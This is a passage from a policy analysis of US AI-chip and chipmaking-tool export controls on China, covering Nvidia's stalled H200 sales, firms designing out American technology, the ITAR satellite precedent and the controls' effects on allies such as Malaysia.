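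About 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong by early November, according to Reuters reporting in AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). China left them in storage even though it was short of AI chips. Since the H100 and H200 have the same TPP, the stored chips amount to about 600,000 H100-equivalents, two-thirds of the processing power Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce in all of 2026.

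In the quarter that ended on 25 October, Nvidia's revenue in China from licensed Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H200, was $2.4 billion. If Nvidia had sold all 600,000 of the chips that were in Hong Kong for that sum, they would have averaged $4,000 each, a small fraction of the price of an H200. Nvidia therefore probably still owned most of them.

On 17 November Colette Kress, Nvidia's chief financial officer, told analysts that shipments of US-approved AI chips to China had ended, but did not explain why or say whether they might resume, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Betz's *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (2026) reports that Nvidia's forecast for the next quarter excludes Chinese data-centre revenue. Harvey Jones, Nvidia's newly appointed chair, said that "national security dynamics are making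 major changes in our marketplace", which could refer to either the American or the Chinese government. His remarks appear in the Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026), which took them from Bloomberg.

### Companies that want Nvidia and a state that does not

Chinese companies wanted the chips despite their government's reluctance, and they would not have paid so much for them if they had a good substitute. By the end of October, an eight-chip H200 server cost more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) on the mainland, three times the price a year earlier.

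They also rushed to order a weaker product. BNN Bloomberg's *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over US$35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders* (2026), another Reuters report, describes orders from the three companies for more than three million RTX PRO 5500 cards. The card is meant for powerful desktop computers, but it is among the best Nvidia products that American rules still let Chinese companies buy. Chinese customers ordered more than six million in total, while Nvidia reportedly expected to make no more than three million for the whole world in 2027. One source said Nvidia had warned partners they might get 5% to 10% of what they asked for. True demand was probably lower than the orders suggest, because customers who expect rationing tend to order more than they need, but it was still very large for a company whose share of China's data-centre market had supposedly fallen to nothing.

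The dependence argument is partly right. Chinese companies still prefer Nvidia after four years of controls, even with Huawei's chips on the market. But the argument holds only if companies decide what they buy, and in 2026 the Chinese government restricted their purchases without blocking them all. According to AsiaOne, The Information reported in July that officials would let companies buy limited quantities of H200s for training, perhaps fewer than 200,000 in total, and wanted them to use Chinese processors for inference (running finished models).

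That division suits Beijing well, because China gets foreign chips for the work its own chips do worst and Huawei keeps the orders it can fill. American sales of H200s would then relieve the Chinese shortage where it is most severe without winning back much of the market, so sales on these terms look like a poor way to keep China dependent.

### Other explanations for the refusal

China might have behaved differently if the United States had made a better offer. The H200 was a Hopper chip, and Nvidia had since released Blackwell and, by November 2026, was shipping its successor, Vera Rubin. A government may turn down a chip two generations behind and still welcome the latest one. Beijing may even have held out for Blackwell in a later trade deal. The conditions could also have put it off, since Chinese cloud companies would have had to give a list of their customers to an American agency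 through the exporter.

Bans that China expects are harder to interpret. Jordamøn argues, much as Castro does, that China learned from each reversal in US policy not to rely on American chips. That is a good reason for China to invest in Huawei.

Fear of a future ban is a much weaker reason to turn away hardware that is already in Hong Kong. Chips keep working after a ban on further sales, so a buyer who expects one should stock up first, as Huawei did with foreign memory in late 2024. Beijing could have imported the 600,000 chips and still subsidised Huawei. Instead, it kept them out, giving up computing power to protect demand for Chinese chips. Fear of hidden flaws might explain that choice better, especially while Congress was discussing location tracking for exported chips, but officials would then have had little reason to admit even 10,000 for ByteDance.

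The events of 2026 also don't show what China would have done without the controls. The best evidence for the dependence argument is still that Nvidia kept nearly the whole Chinese market until 2022, even though the Chinese government wanted domestic suppliers. Perhaps uninterrupted sales would have kept Huawei small. But Washington cannot restore that market by issuing licences, because Beijing has since acquired both the means to limit chip imports and a motive to do so, which surely came in part from the controls.

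### CUDA and the cost of leaving it

Developers have always depended on Nvidia partly because of its software. Most AI developers write their models in PyTorch, a free programming framework that passes each calculation to a library of routines. On Nvidia hardware, those routines run on CUDA, which Nvidia launched in the 2000s and has refined ever since. A developer who uses only standard operations may never see CUDA. To move to Huawei's chips, such a developer installs an adapter that redirects PyTorch's calls to CANN, Huawei's equivalent of CUDA.

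Leading laboratories have a harder time switching. They write their own low-level routines, called kernels, to get the most from a particular chip, and a kernel written for Nvidia's chips generally needs rewriting for an Ascend. They also tune the software that passes data among thousands of chips. Even then, the new system may give slightly different numerical results, and engineers have to find out whether the differences matter.

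Hardware faults and software gaps matter more in training than in inference. A training run repeats the same steps for weeks, each starting from the result of the last, so a small error can build up and a single failed chip can interrupt the whole system. Inference requests are separate, so if one goes wrong, the operator can run it again on another machine. Inference also repeats a fixed set of operations for a finished model, so a few well-written kernels can handle much of the computation.

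The cost of moving a model to Chinese chips is mostly a one-off. Suppose a company has to spend $20 million on engineers and testing to move a model to Ascend chips. If it spends $1 billion a year running the model, it would recover that cost within a year if Chinese hardware did the same work for only 2% less. A start-up that spends $40 million a year would need a saving of 50%. Large companies with heavy inference loads therefore have the most reason to switch first, and Beijing's preference for Chinese inference chips gives them another reason to do so.

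Chinese developers are already turning to domestic chips. DeepSeek's V4 model, released in spring 2026, runs on Huawei's Ascend 950PR. Jordamøn reports that ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba have all placed bulk orders for Ascend chips, enough to raise prices by about 20% within weeks. Alibaba and Baidu also design their own accelerators.

Fewer models have been trained on Chinese chips. Huawei trained Pangu Ultra MoE, a language model with 718 billion parameters, on about 6,000 of its Ascend chips in 2025. The speech and language company iFlytek trains its Spark models on Huawei hardware, and Zhipu also used Huawei hardware to train GLM-Image, an image generator it released in January 2026. DeepSeek tried to train on Ascend chips but gave up and went back to Nvidia.

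These companies differ in their access to Nvidia's chips. Huawei, iFlytek and Zhipu are on the Entity List. DeepSeek, ByteDance and Alibaba have had more ways to get American hardware legally, and they have kept using it for their most demanding work. This is weak evidence, because the companies are few and Huawei would favour its own product anyway. Still, the pattern supports opponents of tighter controls on one point, which is that developers who can get Nvidia's chips have been slower to learn to train without them.

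The effect is also hard to reverse. A company that has rewritten its kernels for Ascend still has them when Nvidia returns to the market, and can split its orders between the two suppliers according to price. Coding models make the rewriting cheaper, since much of the work is translating and testing code. If this reduces dependence on CUDA, selling more Nvidia chips would at best slow the change.

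### What American suppliers lose

Export controls do cost American suppliers money, as the argument about research funding assumes. In a 2024 New York Fed study, Crosignani, Silva and colleagues compared American companies whose Chinese customers BIS had restricted with similar companies that were not affected. The affected suppliers' shares fell relative to what market movements would have predicted, by an average of $857 million in market value per company and about $130 billion in total. Their profits and employment also declined, as did bank lending to them.

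The suppliers went further than the law required and became more likely to end relationships with other Chinese customers, including ones BIS had not targeted. The researchers found no sign that the suppliers replaced the lost customers with new ones at home or in friendly countries.

Those results matter because they come from real companies, but they are weak evidence about research. Market value reflects what investors expect a company to earn over many years, and a fall in it does not itself reduce research spending. Most of the restrictions in the study also came before the boom in demand for AI chips, so its average supplier was in a very different position from Nvidia today.

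*Decoupling Risks*, a 2025 ITIF study, models what would happen to research spending if American chip companies lost the Chinese market completely. It estimates that they would lose about $77 billion of sales in the first year and cut research spending by about $14 billion, or 24%. That works out to a cut of about 18 cents for each dollar of lost sales.

ITIF's result depends on two assumptions. The first is that US companies lose all chip sales to China, including ordinary chips for phones, cars and appliances, most of which the United States still lets them sell. The second is that research spending falls in proportion to revenue. That is plausible for a company that already spends all it can afford on research, but Nvidia's accounts show that it is far from that position.

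| Nvidia's fiscal year, ending in January | Revenue | Research and development | Research as a share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $27.0 billion | $7.3 billion | 27% |
| 2024 | $60.9 billion | $8.7 billion | 14% |
| 2025 | $130.5 billion | $12.9 billion | 10% |
| 2026 | $215.9 billion | $18.5 billion | 9% |

Nvidia's revenue grew eightfold over these years while its research budget grew two and a half times. Each extra dollar of revenue came with about 6 cents of extra research spending, a third of ITIF's ratio. If the same pattern held and Nvidia won the entire $50 billion market that Huang describes in China, it would spend about $3 billion more a year on research, compared with $9 billion more at ITIF's ratio.

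Even $3 billion would be useful, but Nvidia does not need to get it from China. In the quarter to October 2026, Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion, twice as much as a year earlier. Licensed sales to China brought in $2.4 billion, or 2% of that. In the same quarter, the company returned $28.1 billion to its shareholders, three times its total operating expenses of $9.2 billion. Its managers could raise the research budget substantially whenever they saw good projects.

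The controls did not reduce Nvidia's China revenue at first. The company's reported sales to China and Hong Kong rose from $5.8 billion in fiscal 2023 to $17.1 billion in fiscal 2025, because Chinese customers bought large numbers of the weaker chips that the rules allowed. The losses came with the H20 decision in 2025.

The argument that lost chip sales would hurt research is stronger for smaller companies. AMD spent about a quarter of its 2024 revenue on research, so losing a market is more likely to force it to choose between projects. A policy that weakened AMD but hardly affected Nvidia could also leave American buyers with less competition among their suppliers.

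Opponents of tighter controls also worry about the money that goes to Huawei. Jordamøn puts Huawei's expected revenue from AI chips at $12 billion in 2026, up from $7.5 billion in 2025. But Huawei's research budget for 2026 is on course to be about three times that revenue. The company pays for its chip programme largely with income from its phone and telecoms businesses, with help from the state. Selling H200s in China would reduce Huawei's income from AI chips but not its larger sources of income.

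### Chips that find another buyer

Supporters of the controls answer the complaint about revenue more simply, by saying that Nvidia can sell the same chips to someone else. Suppose Nvidia can make 100 chips, China wants 20 and the rest of the world wants 110. Nvidia loses no sales if it is banned from selling to China, because other customers buy all 100. If the rest of the world wants only 85, Nvidia loses 15 sales.

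At present the first case is closer to the truth. Nvidia's total revenue doubled in a year when it sold very little to China, and it cannot meet the Chinese orders it is allowed to fill. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia can only fulfill 1% of China's massive $70 billion GPU order* puts the share of RTX PRO 5500 orders Nvidia can supply even lower than the Reuters sources do. When news of those orders came out, Nvidia blamed the export rules, according to Stan (2026) in *Nvidia blames "outdated" curbs as China orders $35bn of RTX PRO 5500s*. The rules explain why Chinese companies want so many workstation cards, but limited production causes the shortage.

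If Nvidia can sell everything it makes, scarcity answers the complaint and also strengthens the case for the controls. A chip that a Chinese company cannot buy then goes to an American or allied one, so the ban limits China's computing power while adding to that of the United States and its allies. The January rule's conditions on supply and foundry capacity rest on the same reasoning.

The 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong fit this reply badly. If other customers had been eager for them, Nvidia could have sold them elsewhere during the months Beijing held them up. The company may have hoped until November that Beijing would relent, or customers with access to Blackwell may not have wanted an older chip at that price. The H20 write-off is a clearer exception, since Nvidia had made that chip for a single market and lost billions of dollars when the market closed without warning. Abrupt rule changes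 cause such losses, so a strict rule that stayed in place would cause fewer of them.

The reply also depends on the boom, because if demand outside China fell below what Nvidia can produce, each refused sale would become lost revenue. American toolmakers such as Applied Materials and Lam Research are more exposed to such losses. They can usually build another machine when someone orders one, so turning down a Chinese order does not free up a machine for a customer waiting elsewhere.

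## Whether production moves beyond the reach of American licences

A toolmaker that needs a licence to ship a machine from California may be able to build the same machine in Singapore and ship it from there. Opponents of tighter controls expect companies to find many such ways around the licence requirement, and they argue that each new restriction leaves less of the chip industry under American jurisdiction. Supporters reply that companies gain little by moving if the requirement follows American technology abroad. Whether the requirement can follow depends on what a company moves.

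### Four ways to avoid a licence

Companies and countries can respond to tighter controls in four ways, and the foreign direct product rule works much better against some of them than others. An American supplier can move its factory abroad. A foreign supplier can take over sales that its American rival has to refuse (backfilling). A foreign manufacturer can remove American parts and technology from its product (designing out). Finally, a country can build a separate supply chain, with domestic companies at every stage.

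| Response | Example | What the rule can do |
|---|---|---|
| Moving a factory | An American company builds machines for China in Malaysia | Stop it, because the machine still depends on American technology |
| Backfilling | A Japanese company sells China an etching machine that its American rival may not sell | Stop it in law, but BIS has exempted Japan, the Netherlands and other partners |
| Designing out | A European company replaces the American parts in its machine | Make it harder by covering more inputs, but only until the company has replaced them all |
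| Separate supply chain | A Chinese foundry uses Chinese machines and software | Very little, except where the chain still needs foreign parts |

American jurisdiction also has little effect if BIS cannot enforce it. When SMIC uses American machines to make an advanced chip for Huawei, the chip can fall under American rules, but BIS has no practical way to stop one Chinese company delivering it to another. BIS can only withhold the machines, parts and servicing that SMIC still needs from abroad.

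In CSIS's *Designing Out U.S. Technology*, the think tank's trade specialist William Reinsch adds a variant, in which a company "designs around" a control by developing a new technology that makes the restricted item unnecessary. Huawei is attempting this with LogicFolding, which stacks older circuits to make up for the lithography machines SMIC cannot buy. Reinsch's examples include the Jasminer X4, a Chinese cryptocurrency chip whose designers bonded the processor directly to memory to improve its performance.

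### Satellites without American parts

Opponents' best-documented precedent comes from the space industry. In 1996 the United States moved commercial satellites from the State Department's munitions rules to the Commerce Department's more flexible ones. Soon afterwards a Chinese rocket carrying an American-built satellite failed. The American manufacturers Hughes and Loral later paid heavy fines over allegations that they had helped Chinese engineers find the causes of this failure and an earlier one. Members of Congress feared the advice would improve China's missiles, and a 1998 law returned satellites to the munitions rules from 1999.

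Those rules include a "see-through" provision. Milbank's *ITAR Reform a Work in Progress* explains that any foreign product containing a part controlled by the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR) becomes subject to the regulations. A French company that put one such part in a satellite needed American permission to export the whole satellite. The data-centre rule of November 2026 similarly sets no minimum share of American content.

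The French company Alcatel Space began advertising "ITAR-free" satellites in 2002, and its successor, Thales Alenia Space, continued to sell them. According to The Space Review, Chinese operators stopped buying satellites subject to US export rules and chose European ones instead.

#### How far the American share fell

Estimates of the American share of the satellite market vary widely, probably because they count different things, but they all show a large drop.

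| Account | Before the change | After it |
|---|---|---|
| US Air Force and Commerce Department study, 2007 | 63% (1996–1998) | 41% (2002–2005) |
| Industry study reported by the Los Angeles Times | about 75% | 45% (2000) |
| The Space Review | 83% | 50% |
| CSIS figures reported by Breaking Defense | about 70% | under 30% (2008) |

The Los Angeles Times' *Satellite-Export Curbs Hurting U.S. Makers, Study Says* covers the industry study and reports fears that the United States could lose its lead permanently. Reinsch, then speaking for exporters, said in Via Satellite's *Recovering from ITAR Possibly Tough for U.S. Satellite Industry* (2011), "This is market share that is permanently lost."

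The United States later regained the share it had lost. *The Myth of "ITAR-Free"* (Hoffner, 2020) extended the figures past 2008, where most earlier studies had stopped. By 2009 the American share was already returning to its pre-1999 level, and in 2013 it reached 69%, higher than in any earlier year of the series. Satellites were still under the munitions rules then, because Congress did not allow their removal until the defence act for 2013, and the change took effect only in November 2014.

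#### What else explains the fall

Manufacturers' revenue from a satellite is counted in the year it is launched, usually at least three years after it was ordered. Many of the satellites included in the 63% share were therefore ordered in the early 1990s, when the munitions rules also applied. The first ITAR-free satellite was launched in April 2005, so these satellites can account for very little of the drop to 41% between 2002 and 2005.

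The dot-com crash is a better explanation for part of that drop. Iridium and Globalstar, two American satellite operators, went bankrupt, and a third, Teledesic, cancelled its plans for a large constellation. American manufacturers would have lost these important customers at home under any export rules. Via Satellite (2008) also cites outsourcing and offshoring as causes, and Hoffner points out that Europe and China had security reasons to build their own space industries.

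Hoffner's case is strong for whole satellites but weaker for parts. If a European manufacturer replaces an American component, the component maker loses a sale, but the American share of finished satellites does not change. American satellite makers could therefore recover while their suppliers kept losing business. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The First Barrier* found that European companies were "slowly but surely" designing American components out of systems from satellites to rocket motors.

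In a Commerce Department survey that Hoffner reproduces, 22.5% of the companies that answered said export rules had led foreign organisations to design out or avoid American space products. Only 1.9% said the rules had caused production or research to move out of the United States. The first figure may be too high, because companies that disliked the rules had a reason to blame them for lost business, but it is about twelve times the second.

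The money lost is uncertain too. The 2007 study put lost foreign sales from 2003 to 2006 at $2.35 billion, or about $590 million a year. Breaking Defense reports that the Aerospace Industries Association, a trade body, estimated a loss of $21 billion in satellite manufacturing revenue from 1999 to 2009, or roughly $2 billion a year.

#### What happened to the ITAR-free satellite

Thales failed to remove every American part. A State Department investigation found that its most profitable "ITAR-free" model, the Spacebus 4000, had contained controlled components all along. Some American suppliers, including Aeroflex of New York, had neglected to get licences for them. By 2013 Thales had dropped the whole line. A see-through rule can therefore make complete removal very hard, although the investigation came too late to stop the sales.

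The 2014 reform eased licensing for most commercial satellites but kept the embargo on China, allowing no American content in satellites bound there. Hoffner argues that keeping these restrictions made the reform politically possible. The reform also gave European manufacturers much less reason to avoid American parts in satellites for countries such as Brazil or Canada.

### American toolmakers' factories abroad

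Factory relocation was rare in the satellite survey, but it has been common among companies that make chipmaking tools. CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* compares what Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA sold to China with the value of chipmaking tools exported to China from the United States. The two figures would be about equal if the companies shipped everything from the United States.

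| Year | Sales to China ÷ exports from the US | Approximate share shipped from the US |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 1.1 | 91% |
| 2020 | 1.5 | 67% |
| 2021 | 1.6 | 63% |
| 2024 | 3.1 | 32% |

The last column is one divided by the ratio. It is only approximate, because the trade figures also include other companies' exports.

Industry sources told CSIS that companies had originally moved much of this business to avoid the controls legally. Some of the early rules applied only to goods that left the United States. In 2020 KLA's chief executive, Rick Wallace, told analysts that, as the company understood it, a new rule would affect the tools KLA made in California. KLA also had factories in Israel and Singapore. Since then, KLA and Applied Materials have committed to large expansions in Singapore, and Lam has built its largest factory in Malaysia.

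Firms also had reasons besides the controls to move production. Most large chip factories are in Asia, and Lam Research's *Form 10-K* (2025), its annual report to American regulators, says the company has sites in Asia, Europe and the United States to meet customers' needs. But the ratio rose by only about a third in the four years to 2020, then nearly doubled between 2021 and 2024, as the controls tightened.

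The United States lost factory jobs when production moved to Southeast Asia, but it can still require licences for the most sensitive chipmaking tools made there. The December 2024 rule on foreign-made tools also covers those that subsidiaries of American companies make in countries such as Malaysia. *The Silicon Curtain* (Rapa, 2024) explains that another rule bars American citizens and permanent residents from supporting certain chip production in China, even if they work for a foreign company abroad.

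Narrow controls had caused much of this loss. CSIS concludes that "half measures" have nearly all the drawbacks of an aggressive policy and few of its strategic benefits. A company has less reason to build in Malaysia if it expects the next rule to apply there too.

### Sales that went to Tokyo Electron and ASML

Backfilling is harder for Washington to stop, because the companies that benefit are based in allied countries. The tool rule exempts 33 countries, including Japan and the Netherlands, whose own controls apply instead and only partly match the American ones.

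*Selling the Forges of the Future*, an October 2025 report by the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, uses sales figures that five large makers of chipmaking equipment gave Congress. Between 2022 and 2024, the three American makers' sales to Chinese companies on at least one of three American restriction lists fell by 56%, to $786 million. The other two makers, ASML and Tokyo Electron, each more than tripled their sales to these companies, to $2.98 billion and $1.23 billion respectively.

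Backfilling can explain only part of the foreign companies' gains. The American companies' annual sales to listed customers fell by about $1 billion, while those of the two foreign companies rose by at least $2.8 billion. ASML, which made most of the foreign sales, has no American competitor in lithography, so most of its sales cannot have replaced an American company's. The totals also rise whenever Washington lists an existing customer, even if that customer buys no more than before. Tokyo Electron's sales are better evidence of backfilling, since it competes directly with Applied Materials, Lam and KLA.

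American companies had also found other Chinese customers. Lam's sales to companies already on a list fell by about $900 million between 2023 and 2024. Over the same period, its sales to the larger group of companies that were on a list by February 2025 rose by $2 billion, to $3.7 billion. The committee thinks some of the new customers had taken over the listed companies' role. If so, Chinese buyers were getting round the lists by ordering through unlisted companies, and did not need Japanese suppliers to do so.

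The five toolmakers sold $38 billion worth of equipment and services to China as a whole in 2024, 66% more than in 2022. Caixin Global's *US House Panel Urges Tighter Curbs on Chip Equipment Exports to China* (2025) puts China's share of revenue at up to 44% for Tokyo Electron and 36% for both ASML and Applied Materials. The three American companies' revenue grew faster in China than elsewhere every year from 2016 to 2024. CSIS attributes much of the sales boom to stockpiling by Chinese chipmakers that expected tighter rules. ASML expects China to provide only about 20% of its sales in 2026, according to *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive* (Zhang, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times. Demand for AI chips has also raised ASML's sales elsewhere, which lowers China's share.

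The committee puts Chinese toolmakers' share of the Chinese market at 14% in 2023, up from 6% in 2020. CSIS calculates 9.6% for 2023 and notes that they sold almost entirely to factories making older kinds of chip. Research spending at the eight largest listed Chinese toolmakers grew rapidly before the 2022 controls and somewhat more slowly afterwards.

Reinsch, Whitney and Schleich put more of the blame on American policy in *The Double-Edged Sword of Semiconductor Export Controls*. They argue that unilateral controls have "turbocharged" China's efforts to stop using American tools and have helped companies in third countries win the business. The toolmakers Applied Materials and Onto Innovation funded the report. But supporters of tighter controls also accept that American companies lose market share when allies don't match American controls, as McGuire (2025), the former National Security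 Council official, told a House committee.

McGuire proposes that the allies match the American controls, which is also the aim of the MATCH Act. Washington already has a legal way to impose this. Practically every complex machine contains at least one chip that was almost always made with some American technology or software. The House committee argues that BIS could therefore apply the foreign direct product rule to any Dutch or Japanese machine. The exemption, which BIS granted for diplomatic reasons, stops it from doing so.

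### Why a longer reach can weaken itself

A licence requirement gives companies a motive to remove whatever it attaches to. The motive grows with the business that depends on a licence, while the difficulty grows with the number of inputs a company has to replace. A toolmaker deciding whether to design out American technology can compare the two:

payback time = cost of replacing every covered input ÷ annual profit from sales that would no longer need a licence

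Suppose a European toolmaker could earn $400 million a year from Chinese customers, but BIS refuses to license the sales. Its machine contains American valves that would cost $50 million to replace, electronics that would cost $250 million and a laser that would cost $3 billion. Replacing the valves alone would bring the machine's American content below 25%.

| What needs a licence | Cost of removal | Profit regained each year | Payback time |
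|---|---|---|---|
| Machines for China with more than 25% American content | $50 million | $400 million | under 2 months |
| Machines for China with any American input | $3.3 billion | $400 million | just over 8 years |
| Machines for China and several other markets with any American input | $3.3 billion | $1.2 billion | under 3 years |

In this example, extending the control to more countries undermines it, while the strictest treatment of inputs protects it. The objection that wider reach weakens a control therefore applies mainly to requirements that cover many customers who could otherwise buy freely. The satellite rules of 1999 applied to any controlled part in a sale to almost any foreign buyer, which gave manufacturers a strong motive to remove those parts. The 2014 reform kept the strict treatment of parts for China and relaxed the rules for most other buyers.

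On the same reasoning, the data-centre rule of November 2026 is fairly safe, because it covers any American accelerator but only where Chinese companies use a lot of computing power. The new requirement for Malaysia, Brazil and three other countries carries more risk. A Malaysian operator with no Chinese customers now has a reason to look for accelerators that need no American licence. It will find few for now, because Huawei cannot meet the demand it already has. If BIS grants its licence within weeks, the operator also has little reason to look elsewhere.

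Chinese companies had a strong motive to replace American technology before most of the controls existed. The memory maker YMTC began removing it in 2019, when no significant American export controls applied to the company. CSIS cites Nikkei Asia reporting that more than 800 people at YMTC and its suppliers worked on the project full time. CSIS concludes that no change in policy would persuade Chinese companies to stop. If so, Washington gains little by holding back from a wider control on China for fear of provoking them.

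Allied suppliers have more choice. CSIS quotes a Japanese executive whose company plans to develop "duplicate supply chains", one for an American-led bloc and one for a Chinese-led bloc. If many toolmakers did this, Washington would still control the machines sold in America but would lose control of those sold in China.

American staff are easier to replace than machines. American Affairs reports that the leading American toolmakers had to pull their American employees out of SMIC, YMTC and CXMT when the controls on American staff began in 2022. Industry sources say that Chinese customers have since told suppliers, including foreign ones, to keep American citizens out of the supply chains that serve them. Chinese factories lost valuable help at first, but a Japanese company can meet that demand by assigning a different engineer.

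The House committee, unlike opponents of tighter controls, concludes that the controls should be broader. It argues that narrow controls let Chinese toolmakers replace foreign machines one type at a time, in busy factories where they can learn by working alongside the best equipment. A ban on all advanced and many older tools, it argues, would force them to replace everything at once, with fewer working factories to test their products in. The argument is plausible for factories not yet built. But factories that have already stockpiled foreign machines could keep running, and their owners could then buy their next machines only from Chinese companies. Roger Dassen, ASML's chief financial officer, said in October 2026 that the MATCH Act would speed up China's development of competing technology.

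### How long removal would take

Etching and deposition are among the easier stages to carry out without American suppliers, because Tokyo Electron sells many of the same kinds of machine as Lam and Applied Materials, and the Chinese companies AMEC and Naura compete for less demanding work. A factory that changes supplier has to retune its process and check that yields do not fall, which probably takes months or a few years for each difficult step. Removing every American input from the new machine is much harder. Toolmakers often buy half or more of their components from other companies, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP, and the machine's electronics contain chips made with American tools.

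Chinese companies already have much of the technology for joining several chips in one package, and YMTC uses it in its memory chips. But better packaging doesn't make the individual chips more powerful, so it reduces the need for American technology without ending it.

**Design software.** Around 2019, three companies that CSIS counts as American held about 90% of the Chinese market for chip design software, according to its 2025 report on design tools. Their programs are hard to replace, partly because a foundry describes its manufacturing process in files written for the leading programs. A designer without a compatible program cannot reliably check that the foundry can make the chip. A Chinese program can therefore succeed at SMIC, which has a strong incentive to support it, long before it does at TSMC.

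The same report warns that designing out threatens American leadership and cites a fall in the American share of chip design revenue, from more than 50% in 2015 to 46% in 2020. That fall came before the October 2022 controls and concerns chip sales, not the software used to design chips. The report's summary, CSIS's *The Double-Edged Sword of Semiconductor Export Controls*, still calls the United States the dominant player in design software, with a slowly declining share.

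CXMT is China's main hope for replacing Korean high-bandwidth memory (HBM), but it still buys foreign tools. Four of the five toolmakers in the House investigation counted it as a customer, and Lam's annual report lists equipment for the stacking that HBM requires. A Chinese accelerator with Chinese memory may therefore still depend on American machines used to make that memory. Samsung and SK Hynix could in principle replace their American tools too, but they would have to rebuild production lines whose entire output is already sold, and they would risk losing their American customers.

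Lithography will probably take longest to move beyond the reach of American licences. ASML develops its light sources in San Diego, so it could not quickly make its machines free of American technology even if the Dutch government wanted it to. ASML also depends on the German company Zeiss for its optics, and its 2024 annual report states that without Zeiss it would "effectively cease to be able to conduct our business".

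A Chinese rival would have to replace both companies' work. China's 2015 roadmap called for domestic immersion lithography machines, the most advanced type after extreme ultraviolet, by 2025 and extreme ultraviolet machines by 2030. In October 2025 the House committee found that China had not produced a commercially viable machine of either type, although SMIC was reportedly testing an immersion prototype. CSET's 2021 study *China's Progress in Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* had already listed lithography among the Chinese industry's most serious weaknesses, along with the machines that measure and inspect chips.

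China does not need to replace ASML's machines while the ones it owns still work. When the Dutch government stopped sales of the newest immersion models, Chinese orders for an older one, the NXT:1980i, nearly tripled between 2023 and 2024. In *The Lithography Loophole*, a study for the American Enterprise Institute, Fedasiuk and Torres (2026) count several hundred machines of this general type in China and conclude that these machines can almost certainly print millions of high-end processor dies in 2026. A ban on further sales would leave them in place, but their owners depend largely on ASML for spare parts, repairs and upgrades.

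## What the controls cost allies and partner countries

ASML's engineers keep several hundred lithography machines running in Chinese factories, and data centres in Johor rent Nvidia's chips to Chinese companies. Washington needs foreign governments' help, or at least their tolerance, to stop either. Opponents of tighter controls argue that Washington is losing both because it harms allies and partners with a policy they did not choose. So far, these countries' resentment is much easier to document than the economic damage.

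### The AI Diffusion Rule

In January 2025, days before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which sorted countries into three groups. It was the broadest restriction the US has designed for friendly countries, but it never came into force.

| Group | Examples | Terms for buying advanced chips |
|---|---|---|
| 18 close allies and partners | Britain, Germany, Japan, the Netherlands, South Korea, Taiwan | An exception from the licence requirement |
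| Some 120 other countries | Brazil, India, Israel, Malaysia, Poland, Singapore | Licences up to a national cap |
| Countries under a US arms embargo | China, Iran, Russia | Presumption of denial |

Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg explain that BIS would have approved licences for the middle group by default until a country reached its allocation, and refused them after that. The allocation was 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027 combined. An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so the allocation equalled about 49,900 H100s, or three clusters of the size Meta used to train Llama 3.1 405B.

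Some purchases did not count towards the cap. A buyer could import about 1,700 H100s a year under an exception for small orders. Companies that met security standards could also apply to become "validated end users". A company from the United States or a top-group country needed only one approval to build data centres in most of the world, while a company from a middle-group country needed approval for specified locations. The cap would therefore have mainly limited local companies without this status, with much less effect on Microsoft or Amazon.

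A national allocation of 49,900 chips was very small for a country that wanted to become a data-centre hub. An H100 uses roughly 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server, network and cooling, so the full allocation would draw about 70 megawatts. Malaysia's investment minister said in November 2026 that the country's 117 data centres had a combined maximum demand of about 23,500 megawatts. The allocation would have accounted for only 0.3% of that total, though much of the capacity is for other kinds of computing or does not exist yet.

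The grouping caused as much offence as the numbers. Only ten of the European Union's 27 members were in the top group, so a company could have bought chips freely in Germany but not in neighbouring Poland. Polish ministers protested, as they had reason to consider their country a close American ally, and it spends a larger share of its income on defence than the United States does. Nvidia and Oracle also attacked the rule, and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, warned in February 2025 that customers in the middle group would turn to Chinese suppliers if they could not count on American ones.

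No country reached its cap. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying with most of the rule, BIS announced that it would not enforce it, partly because the rule would have harmed relations with the countries in the middle group. The text stayed in the regulations until November 2026. Some companies may have put off projects in the meantime, but the rule's main measurable effect was diplomatic. Two European commissioners jointly protested against it before it had blocked any sales.

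### Five countries and an American exemption

The November 2026 rule singles out five countries, and Malaysia probably has the most to lose. *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (Mustaffa, 2026) reports that Malaysia's government approved data-centre and cloud investments worth RM123.5 billion (about $30 billion) in the first nine months of 2026. The 86 projects made up 35.2% of all approved investment. *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (CNA, 2026) puts the total since 2021 at nearly $100 billion.

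These figures show how much investment is exposed to the rule, and only part of it is likely to be lost. Investors spend approved money over several years, and sometimes never spend it. Many of the projects are also at little risk. American operators are exempt from the country licence, and the United States was the largest foreign investor in Malaysia across all industries in those nine months, with about RM60 billion, against about RM38 billion each from China and Singapore. Data centres that serve online shops or social networks may qualify for the recommender exemption.

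#### Harm so far and harm to come

The clearest damage so far is to one company. On 24 November BIS added Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company that it suspects of diverting chips, and six related companies to the Entity List. Malaysia's trade ministry then had its investment agency tell data centres not to host the seven companies, lease them space or provide them services. Megaspeed had a large data centre under construction in Johor in October. Its difficulties follow from the allegations against it, so they are a poor measure of how much the rule harms companies that face no allegations.

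Any larger costs are still forecasts. A property consultant in Johor told Mustaffa that capital "has not fled the market, but has become more selective", and that projects dependent on Chinese customers could struggle to find funding. A former manager of a Malaysian data-centre project said that up to half of the future capacity signed for in South-east Asia "may not happen".

That second estimate is probably close to the worst case. The same person explained that operators had signed up for more electricity than they were sure to need, to fix the price early, and had set aside about half of it for Chinese clients. The region would lose half the capacity only if it lost all those clients and replaced none of them. BIS has said it will review licence applications case by case, and a Chinese customer can still rent up to 12 million TPP in a data centre without a licence. Some of the cancelled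 capacity would also be electricity nobody had a firm plan to use.

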